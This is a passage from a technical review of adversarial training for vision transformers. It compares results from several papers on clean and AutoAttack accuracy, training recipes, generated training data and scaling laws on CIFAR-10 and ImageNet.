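Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap of nearly the same size. Their XCiT-S12, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, reached 82.84% clean accuracy and 39.49% under AutoAttack. With ImageNet pretraining, 20 epochs of fine-tuning gave 90.06% and 56.14%. Their pretraining was itself adversarial, so the two gaps may have different causes. The 39.49% reached without pretraining counts against Mo and colleagues' claim that pretraining is necessary. Their default of 40 epochs is also short for a transformer that starts from random weights.

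### Gradient clipping and the optimiser

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results of Mo and colleagues for two pretrained transformers. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, stepwise schedule, basic augmentation | 85.53% / 48.33% | 83.75% / 45.28% |
| The same without gradient clipping | 10.00% / 10.00% | 82.42% / 44.90% |
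| SGD, stepwise schedule, CutMix and Mixup | 83.16% / 49.06% | 83.36% / 46.89% |
| SGD, cyclic schedule, CutMix and Mixup | 83.06% / 48.91% | 81.83% / 45.46% |
| AdamW, stepwise schedule, CutMix and Mixup | 80.76% / 46.76% | 10.00% / 10.00% |
| AdamW, cyclic schedule, CutMix and Mixup | 78.67% / 46.16% | 78.33% / 45.20% |

Without gradient clipping, ViT-B's gradient exploded at the start of training, and both ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at chance level. Clipping only changed a ResNet-50's AutoAttack accuracy from 49.02% to 49.19%, so the instability seems specific to the transformers.

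Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for convolutional networks, beat AdamW in every matched comparison. The stepwise schedule keeps the learning rate at 0.1 for most of the run and divides it by ten at epochs 36 and 38. Mo and colleagues recommend SGD with this schedule, but they tried each optimiser with only one starting learning rate and one weight decay. Debenedetti and colleagues trained their ImageNet models successfully with AdamW, so the ranking may depend on the settings.

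### Starting with weaker attacks

A transformer trained on full-strength attacks from the first batch may learn badly, and both teams found ways to make early training easier. Debenedetti and colleagues raise the perturbation budget from zero to its full value over the first epochs. They tested this with a small XCiT on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using AutoAttack's first component at 4/255. A 20-epoch warm-up raised clean accuracy from 48.46% to 56.10% and robust accuracy from 30.48% to 34.88%. Extending the warm-up to 30 epochs brought no further improvement.

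Mo and colleagues weaken the attack in ways that use the transformer's structure. Attention random dropping changes the gradient that the attacker follows. Each attention block adds its output to its input, so the gradient flows back along two paths. For block $l$, with input $z_{l-1}$, attention $A$, the sum $z'_l$ of the two, and output $z_l$ after the MLP, the method computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{l-1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_l}\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial z'_l}\left(u_l\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z_{l-1}} + 1\right),$$

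where $u_l$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. When $u_l$ is 0, the attack ignores how attention in that block responds to the image. The probability $p$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs, after which training continues as usual.

Perturbation random masking resets the perturbation to zero on a random share of the patches before each PGD step. That share also falls from 1 to 0. At the start, each reset erases the previous step on every patch, so ten steps change a colour value by no more than 2/255. The method is therefore close to a budget warm-up applied patch by patch.

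| CIFAR-10, clean / AutoAttack | ViT-B | DeiT-S | Swin-B | ConViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 83.16% / 49.06% | 81.43% / 47.40% | 83.36% / 46.89% | 54.03% / 30.60% |
| Attention dropping | 84.21% / 49.65% | 81.76% / 47.55% | 81.24% / 44.38% | 84.06% / 48.71% |
| Perturbation masking | 84.31% / 50.01% | 83.02% / 48.27% | 84.07% / 47.25% | 84.05% / 48.72% |
| Both | 84.90% / 50.03% | 83.04% / 48.34% | 84.16% / 47.50% | 84.32% / 48.85% |

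Training clearly went wrong for ConViT, a transformer whose attention starts out resembling a convolution, and adding the two warm-ups fixed it. In the other cases, robust accuracy rose by about one point or less. These small gains are uncertain because Mo and colleagues chose the best of four warm-up lengths separately for each network and method and did not repeat their runs. Clean accuracy also rose, and normalised robust accuracy barely changed. With both warm-ups, it went from 59.0% to 58.9% for ViT-B and stayed at 58.2% for DeiT-S. The warm-ups seem to produce better trained classifiers without making their correct answers harder to overturn.

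### Augmentation and weight decay

Debenedetti and colleagues found that augmentation mattered far more than the warm-up when they trained XCiT-S12 adversarially on ImageNet. They started with the usual transformer recipe of Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment, Random Erasing (which blanks out a rectangle) and a weight decay of 0.05, then changed one ingredient after another.

| Training of XCiT-S12 on ImageNet | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
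|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| With a ten-epoch budget warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Also with light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Also with weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation here means random crops, horizontal flips and small colour changes. Replacing the heavy augmentation with it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.4 points. In ordinary training, without attacks, the same network did better with the usual recipe (80.53%) than with light augmentation and the larger weight decay (78.96%).

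Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is already a strong regulariser. The network has to classify every permitted perturbation of each image correctly, which takes much more capacity than classifying the image alone. Heavy augmentation makes this task harder and uses up capacity without improving generalisation. Their ImageNet-100 results support this. With all four heavy augmentations, the small XCiT had 56.64% clean and 35.38% robust accuracy, compared with 66.78% and 39.22% without them, so the augmentations did not simply trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

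They also found that the usual recipe weakens the attacks used in training. Let $\delta_k$ be the perturbation after $k$ PGD steps and $\delta_O$ the one after 200 steps, which they treat as the strongest available. Their measure is

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k,y)-L(x+\delta_O,y)}{L(x+\delta_O,y)}.$$

A value near zero means that a short attack does nearly as much damage as a long one. Throughout training, short attacks were much closer to full strength against the XCiT trained with the light recipe than against the one trained with heavy augmentation. The light-recipe network was therefore trained on harder examples. This is a plausible reason for its higher robustness, although the comparison does not separate cause from effect.

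Mo and colleagues, by contrast, found that CutMix and Mixup helped on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment hurt. The gains were small. In the results above, ViT-B's AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.7 points while its clean accuracy fell by 2.4, and DeiT-S gained only 0.1 points. The difference in setting may explain the disagreement. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks on 50,000 images, which risks memorisation, whereas the ImageNet networks were trained from random weights on far more images. Augmentation helps when a network overfits but hurts when it underfits, as many networks do under adversarial training.

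Weight decay had to change along with augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues tried seven values on ImageNet-100. A value of 0.5 gave 68.78% clean and 42.02% robust accuracy, while the other six gave robust accuracy between 38.66% and 40.88%. They suspect that stronger decay replaces some of the regularisation lost when heavy augmentation is removed. However, strong decay made training unstable for PoolFormer, which uses simple averaging in place of attention. Mo and colleagues used 0.0001 with SGD and 0.3 with AdamW, but these values are not directly comparable because the two optimisers apply weight decay differently.

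### XCiT and the results on CIFAR-10

XCiT computes attention between feature channels (the positions within the token vectors) instead of between tokens, so its attention table does not grow with the number of patches. It also creates its patches with a short stack of convolutions. On ImageNet-100, XCiT-S12 kept 54.80% accuracy under AutoAttack's first component, compared with 33.32% for DeiT-S, a model of similar size.

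For CIFAR-10, Debenedetti and colleagues pretrained their networks adversarially on ImageNet at 8/255, reduced the stride of the convolutions to suit 32×32 images, and fine-tuned for 20 epochs with TRADES.

| Network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.80% | 41.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| XCiT-S12, usual recipe in pretraining | 89.07% | 54.37% |
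| XCiT-S12, light recipe in pretraining | 90.06% | 56.14% |
| XCiT-M12, light recipe | 91.30% | 57.27% |
| XCiT-L12, light recipe | 91.73% | 57.58% |

The light recipe gained 13 points on ImageNet but less than 2 on CIFAR-10. XCiT-S12 beat Mo and colleagues' ViT-B by 6 points with less than a third as many weights, but the adversarial pretraining and TRADES could account for much of the difference.

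Comparisons with convolutional networks need care because Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the change in image size hurt their ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 that Mo and colleagues trained reached 49.02%. With the same pretraining, basic augmentation and gradient clipping, Mo and colleagues got 48.33% from ViT-B, 49.19% from ResNet-50 and 51.05% from a WideResNet-50. ViT-B therefore had no advantage on CIFAR-10 under adversarial training, even though it has more weights than either convolutional network. The light recipe also helped a convolutional network on ImageNet, where ConvNeXt-T failed to train without it but reached 44.44% under AutoAttack with it, above XCiT-S12.

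Debenedetti and colleagues also checked whether AutoAttack works properly on XCiT, an adversarially trained transformer. Of the more than 2,000 ImageNet images that withstood both APGD attacks, FAB succeeded on one and Square Attack on none. Accuracy fell smoothly to about zero as the perturbation budget grew to 16/255. These results are evidence against gradient masking in XCiT, but the check did not include attacks aimed at attention.

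### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting occurs when accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter described it in 2020 for convolutional networks, where it typically starts soon after the learning rate first drops. The smaller training steps let the network fit details of the attacked training images that do not appear in new images.

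The usual remedy is early stopping. Debenedetti and colleagues keep the checkpoint that scored highest under FGSM during training. This choice should be based on images outside the final test set, because selecting on the test set inflates the reported robustness. Mo and colleagues achieve a similar effect by lowering the learning rate only in the last few epochs. When they doubled training to 80 epochs, neither ViT-B nor Swin-B improved, and robustness may have fallen, whereas standard training benefits from much longer runs.

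*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFER, a 2025 method that reduces this kind of overfitting by fine-tuning only selected layers with sharpness-aware minimisation.

### Catastrophic overfitting and fast training

Single-step training takes much less computation than ten-step training but can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand only the attack it trains on. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy.

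Teymourian and colleagues trace this to the fixed size of the attack. They moved images different distances along the FGSM direction and tested a network that had failed in this way. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255. The network's decision boundary had bent so that the usual attack jumped over the region of wrong answers, which PGD reached with its smaller steps.

Their method, SORA, varies the size of the step. It starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient $g$ there. It then moves each colour value in the direction of the gradient's sign, by a random distance between zero and $\alpha^*$. The weight update on the attacked image yields a second gradient $g'$ at almost no extra cost, and the method uses both to set

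$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\frac{16}{255},\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right), \qquad v \approx \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\|g\|_1},$$

where $v$ is a running average over batches (if $v$ reaches 1, the step takes its maximum). If the loss is linear near the image, the two gradients agree, $v$ is close to 1 and the step is as long as allowed. If the gradients disagree, the loss surface is curved and the step shrinks, to about 5/255 when $v$ is zero. The method never clips the perturbation back to 8/255, so training images can change by more than the test budget. Each update takes two gradient computations.

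The team also tracks the cosine similarity between $g$ and $g'$, which they call PertAlign. It begins to drop shortly before the collapse. For vision transformers it stayed close to 1, whereas for ResNets it could fall to about 0.7, and Teymourian and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting. These are their results for a ViT-Small, with PathMNIST standing for a set of 28×28 medical images in nine classes:

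| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 38.04% | 25.41% | 25.39% | 21.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, random start | 42.71% | 26.55% | 26.26% | 22.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | SORA | 37.48% | 25.23% | 25.16% | 21.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-step PGD | 45.70% | 26.82% | 26.52% | 22.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 23.01% | 11.37% | 11.31% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | SORA | 22.98% | 11.52% | 11.51% | 8.31% |
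| CIFAR-100 | Two-step PGD | 29.08% | 12.13% | 11.80% | 8.61% |
| PathMNIST | FGSM | 56.96% | 82.40% | 8.15% | 8.02% |
| PathMNIST | SORA | 76.70% | 51.96% | 34.25% | 25.74% |
| PathMNIST | Two-step PGD | 74.28% | 49.89% | 46.94% | 43.09% |

On CIFAR-10, even plain FGSM training did not collapse, so SORA had no collapse to prevent and scored no better than the simpler methods. The PathMNIST results show that transformers can still collapse, since the FGSM-trained ViT had 82.40% accuracy under FGSM but 8.15% under PGD. SORA prevented that collapse, though two-step PGD training was far more robust with one extra gradient computation per update.

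The stability on CIFAR-10 may instead come from underfitting. Trained without attacks, this ViT-Small reached only 72.95% accuracy, compared with over 93% for well-trained transformers without pretraining. A network that fits its training data so poorly may be unable to learn the behaviour that catastrophic overfitting requires. Repeating the test with a stronger transformer would help to show whether this is the cause.

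Teymourian and colleagues say that convolutional networks generally outperform ViTs on datasets of this size. This was true in their PathMNIST experiments with SORA, where a ResNet-18 reached 84.02% clean accuracy and 38.94% under AutoAttack. With two-step PGD training, however, the ViT was slightly more accurate than the ResNet-18 under AutoAttack (43.09% versus 42.36%), even though its clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower.

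### A theory of benign overfitting

Benign overfitting occurs when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still does well on new data. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen when a simplified vision transformer undergoes adversarial training.

In their setting, each image consists of $M$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and belongs to one of two classes. The first patch is one of two fixed signal vectors, at right angles to each other and of equal length $\|\mu\|$, and it determines the class. All other patches are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, at right angles to both signals. The attacker may move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The network is

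$$f(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\big(x_l^\top W_Q W_K^\top X^\top\big)\,X W_V w_O,$$

and the sign of $f(X)$ gives the class. This is one layer of attention followed by an average over the patches. Training changes the query, key and value matrices and leaves the output vector $w_O$ fixed.

The theorem assumes that $d$ is very large compared with the square of the number of training images $N$, that the number of patches stays bounded, that the initial weights and learning rate are small, and that the signal is strong enough relative to the noise for the amount of data. It also assumes that the attacker finds the worst perturbation exactly. Adversarial training then brings the loss on attacked training images close to zero, and with high probability the errors on new images satisfy

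$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-C\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-C(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant. In effect, the attack shortens the signal by τ. If the bound on clean error is $10^{-8}$, an attack half as long as the signal weakens the bound on robust error to $10^{-2}$.

If τ is below roughly $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the length of the queries and keys, training proceeds much as it would without attacks, and the attention layer learns to pick out the signal patch. For larger τ, up to the order of $\|\mu\|$, the perturbations cancel the updates to attention, so its weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still generalise, but it needs a clearer signal or more data, and it learns more slowly. The guarantee does not hold for τ above this range.

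Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with the theory. But the model omits most of a working vision transformer, including stacked layers, residual connections, separate MLP blocks, normalisation, position embeddings and the class token. It also represents an object as a fixed vector that always fills the same patch, whereas objects in CIFAR-10 images vary in appearance and position.

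The theorem's assumptions are just as far from practice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $N^2$ is 2.5 billion, while a 4×4 patch has 48 colour values and a ViT-Base token has 768. The theorem also describes a network that fits its attacked training images almost perfectly, but the ViT-Base that Mo and colleagues trained from scratch misclassified about 70% of such images.

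## Adding data, generated images and model size

XCiT-L12, the most robust CIFAR-10 transformer described so far, keeps 57.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Several networks trained on tens of millions of generated images keep more than 70%. Most of that gain comes from the generated images and longer training, and much less comes from the choice between a transformer and a WideResNet.

### Why robustness needs more data

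A linear classifier illustrates the reason. Suppose two classes of image differ only in a faint pattern, which raises each of the 3,072 colour values by $m$ in one class and lowers it by $m$ in the other. Random noise in each value, with standard deviation $s = 10m$, hides the pattern. The classifier reverses the sign of the training images from the second class, averages all $n$ training images, and uses the result as its weights $w$. Each weight then equals $m$ plus an error of typical size $10m/\sqrt{n}$.

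On a new image, these errors mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can make every error count. Moving each value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the errors inflate that sum. The two accuracies are approximately

$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{s\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{s\|w\|_2}\right),$$

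where μ is the list of pattern values and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. With a budget of half the pattern's strength, they work out as follows:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 29% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| Unlimited | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Reaching 95% robust accuracy takes ten times as many images as reaching 95% clean accuracy. This factor depends on the numbers chosen, and a better learning rule might need fewer images. In general, though, small errors in the weights reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary images but greatly under attack.

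Transformers should need even more data because they also have to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B/2, a ViT-Base with 2×2 patches, with and without generated images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with CIFAR-10 images alone and 73.52% with 80% generated images, a gain of almost 17 points. For a WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers, with 16 times the standard number of filters), RobustBench lists 57.14% without extra data and 70.69% with 50 million generated images, a gain of 13.6 points. The transformer's larger gain fits this expectation, but the two comparisons use different attacks and the WideResNets also had different training recipes.

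### How generated images enter adversarial training

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Most recent work on CIFAR-10 uses one called the elucidating diffusion model (EDM). *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the widely used EDM images come from a model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. They therefore add no outside photographs and work more like a very powerful form of augmentation.

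The model takes a class as input, and that class becomes the image's label. Some images will not look like their class, so *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) filters the generated images. It scores 5 million of them with an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 and keeps the million that the network classifies most confidently. Filtering removes bad images, but probably also some useful difficult ones. *Raising the Bar* selected its million images without using the scores, to avoid bias from the classifier.

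Every training batch then mixes real and generated images in a fixed ratio. *Better Diffusion Models* uses 30% real images with the million-image set and 20% with larger sets. An epoch is still 50,000 images, so training for 2,000 epochs uses 100 million images. With 20% real images and a set of 50 million generated ones, each real image appears 400 times and each generated image only 1.6 times on average. Repeating the generated images so rarely leaves much less opportunity for robust overfitting.

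Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs at several ratios:

| Share of generated images | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

They take the peak at 90%, compared with 80% for WideResNets, as further evidence that transformers are data-hungry. The last three rows differ by less than the sampling error, so they do not support this. More surprisingly, training without any real images barely lowers accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found much the same for a WideResNet, which reached 71.7% under AutoAttack after training on generated images alone.

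The quality of generated images can matter more than their number. Among the earlier results that Wu and colleagues list, a WideResNet-70-16 trained on 100 million images from an older generator reached 66.11%, while one trained on 50 million EDM images reached 70.69%. Both trained for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size.

A large set also needs a long training run. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on 20 million EDM images for 400 epochs and reached 63.03%. *Better Diffusion Models* reached 67.31% with the same design and number of images, but with 2,400 epochs and batches four times as large. At 50,000 images per epoch, the shorter run processes only 20 million images in total, some of them real, so it cannot have used the whole generated set.

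The diffusion model can also help more directly. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, add a term to the TRADES loss:

$$L = L_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\, d(x_t, y)\big).$$

Here $h(x')$ is the classifier's internal representation of the attacked image, $d(x_t,y)$ is the frozen diffusion model's representation of a slightly noisy copy of the original, and $g$ is a small network that maps one to the other. The term trains the classifier to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. The paper reports consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with WideResNets and ViT-B/2 trained on up to 50 million generated images.

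### A transformer above WideResNet

Wu and colleagues claim to be the first to show that a vision transformer can surpass WideResNet in adversarial robustness on small datasets. They trained ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2 on the 50 million EDM images, with 20% real images in the mix. They used ten-step TRADES with β = 3 and label smoothing of 0.4, which moves part of the target probability from the true class to the others. Their optimiser, Lion, uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, so it takes steps of equal size in every weight.

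The training ran on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI accelerators. At the reported speeds, 2,000 epochs of ViT-B/2 take about 2.6 hours, and 10,000 epochs of ViT-L/2 take about 43 hours.

The table compares the transformers with WideResNets (WRN) from *Better Diffusion Models* and from Bartoldson and colleagues. Where known, the epoch counts for the last two are the number of images shown divided by 50,000.

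| Network | Weights | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |
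| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | not stated | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The paper's headline result is 74.97%, though its full results table lists 74.94%. The headline figure is 3.9 points higher than the 71.07% of the previous best WideResNet variant. That network used the same 50 million generated images but trained for only 2,000 epochs, a fifth as long as the transformer.

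### Separating the architecture from data and compute

The fairest comparison is between ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16, because both were trained for 2,000 epochs with the same generated images and batch size. The transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.62 points higher, and it uses 56% as much computation per image (21.85 billion operations against 38.81 billion).

That lead is about as large as the standard error of the difference between two separate samples of 10,000 images, which is 0.64 points. Testing both models on the same images reduces this error, but each result comes from a single training run. Wu and colleagues also chose β and the label smoothing after comparing test accuracies, which slightly favours the transformer. With the WideResNet's settings, β = 5 and label smoothing of 0.1, ViT-B/2 scored 93.03% clean and 71.07% under AutoAttack. This reduces its robust lead to 0.38 points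 and puts its clean accuracy just below the WideResNet's.

The optimiser does not explain the result. Changing a WideResNet-28-10 from SGD to Lion moved its AutoAttack accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

Moving from ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 adds another 0.86 points to the improvement over WRN-70-16, and training ViT-L/2 five times as long adds 2.77. Longer training therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total gain of 4.25 points, and the change of architecture at 2,000 epochs accounts for only about a seventh.

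The transformer does better in a second comparison, between ViT-L/2 and WRN-94-16. Each trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. ViT-L/2 leads by 1.23 points, although WRN-94-16 had six times as many distinct generated images, of better quality. But ViT-L/2 probably used more computation. Judging by its training speed, it needs about 3.3 times as much per image as ViT-B/2, or roughly 70 billion operations. Scaling up the figure for WRN-70-16 by number of weights gives about 53 billion for WRN-94-16.

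Results in other settings are similar. At 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, ViT-B/2 beats WRN-70-16 in robust accuracy by 0.54 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and by 0.07 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 2.7 points higher, a clearer advantage than any of its robustness leads at this training length.

Wu and colleagues also stress that ViT-B/2 beats WRN-70-16, a WideResNet with three times as many weights, but WRN-70-16 was an inefficient choice. WRN-82-8 has fewer weights than ViT-B/2 and reached 71.59% robust accuracy, though with better images and more computation. Together, these results show that a transformer can match a WideResNet when both have enough data, and may beat it by about a percentage point.

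### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

As of 2 April 2026, the WRN-94-16 from 2024 is still first in RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10. The best transformer, XCiT-L12, is 44th. It has about 100 million weights and was adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, with no generated images. RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, which is 73.71% for WRN-94-16. The ranking does not include Wu and colleagues' models, the best of which reaches 74.94% under AutoAttack. That model would rank first unless another attack lowered its accuracy below 73.71%.

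The top entry, WRN-94-16, scores 16 points higher than XCiT-L12, but this gap is little evidence about architecture because WRN-94-16 was trained on 300 million generated images. PreActResNet-18, a far smaller convolutional network, also beats XCiT-L12, reaching 58.50% with 100 million images from the older generator.

The second entry shows why the leaderboard lists accuracy under the best known attack as well as under AutoAttack. It adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's features, to WRN-94-16. The modified network reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, apparently a new record. Attacks using BPDA then lowered this to 73.10%, below the accuracy of the network without MeanSparse.

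### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 how far more data and larger networks could raise CIFAR-10 robustness. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. Their measure of image quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. For images of perfect quality, their main formula for the test loss is

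$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ remains however large both become. Poorer images raise both $B$ and $E$. The fitted $E$ was 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images from one of the best generators available.

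The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of training images. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3 times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, WRN-70-16 was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The smaller WRN-82-8, trained with the same amount, beat it by 0.9 points. Using a network half the best size requires only about 10% more training computation, which is often worthwhile because the smaller network takes less computation to run.

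The predicted ceiling on robust accuracy is about 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. Training WRN-94-16 took a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. Its exact value is therefore very uncertain, but there is much better evidence that robust accuracy rises slowly with realistic amounts of compute.

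Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that WRN-94-16 got wrong. Assuming they would all have classified the other 7,371 correctly, the people's average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's is 85.31%. The team judged 727 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, so most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, WRN-94-16 scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%.

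The match with the ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The attack targeted one network, not people, so it did not search for the changes most likely to fool each person. People were also only about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered images. Some of their errors therefore come from difficult photographs. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because a change of 8/255 is supposed to leave the true class intact.

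Later results have beaten the record, but their accuracy of 75% is still too far below the 90% ceiling to test it. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 scored 1.2 points higher than WRN-94-16 with fewer generated images of lower quality, so a law fitted only to WideResNets may not give the right constants for transformers. The WideResNet led the leaderboard for two years, which is consistent with the prediction of slow progress.

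*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a simpler trend, in which each tenfold increase in the number of weights lowers the average attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points. That average covers random perturbations, masks and unusual images instead of worst-case changes of limited size, so the trend cannot predict accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Choosing a method

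When compute is limited, a convolutional network trained on the filtered million-image set is the safest choice. Wu and colleagues list a WideResNet-28-10 that reached 61.51% after 400 epochs with a million generated images, above every XCiT model. PreActResNet-18 needs even less compute and reached 56.66% with a million images on RobustBench. Starting with ordinary training may save a little more. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports using 8–25% less training compute with comparable or better robustness. With ten-step attacks, saving that much means replacing roughly 9–27% of the adversarial epochs with ordinary ones.

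Adversarial pretraining gives a better starting point for fine-tuning than ordinary pretraining. An adversarially pretrained XCiT-S12 needed only 20 epochs of fine-tuning to reach 56.14% robust accuracy, with 90.06% clean accuracy. PreActResNet-18 is about as robust, but its clean accuracy is only 83.53%. An ordinarily pretrained ViT-Base reached about 50% robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, so the main reason to use one is convenience.

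*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains only a small classifier on features from a frozen diffusion model. This appears to need less compute than adversarial training, which the method does not use, and the paper reports 56% accuracy under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues found that the method relies heavily on randomness when it classifies an image, and that its robust accuracy drops substantially when the attack averages gradients over many random draws.

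ViT-B/2 is a good choice for anyone with tens of millions of generated images and the hardware to train on them, especially where clean accuracy matters. It needs a suitable optimiser, because its clean accuracy was only 75.06% with SGD at the WideResNet's learning rate, although Mo and colleagues found SGD better than AdamW for fine-tuning pretrained transformers. WRN-82-8 is nearly as accurate, and researchers have attacked WideResNets far more thoroughly than vision transformers. Wu and colleagues tested their transformers only with PGD and AutoAttack, so anyone planning to rely on ViT-B/2's robustness should first test it with attacks aimed at its attention.

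## Testing whether compressed representations cause the vulnerability

Adversarial training and generated images make networks more robust, but they don't explain why undefended networks are so easy to fool. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found a possible reason while studying why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They proposed superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. An attacker could exploit the resulting overlap between features.

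*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) turned this suggestion into a theory of attacks and tested it on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The version accepted at ICML 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, has revised experiments. Both versions give good evidence that superposition can make a small artificial classifier vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that it makes a vision transformer vulnerable, and the revised figures weaken that evidence further.

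### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer represents each feature $i$, such as fur or a wheel, as a unit vector $v_i$. If $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, the layer's activation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and the next layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product $v_i^\top h$. This dot product equals $a_i$ when all the vectors are at right angles to each other, but a plane can contain only two such vectors.

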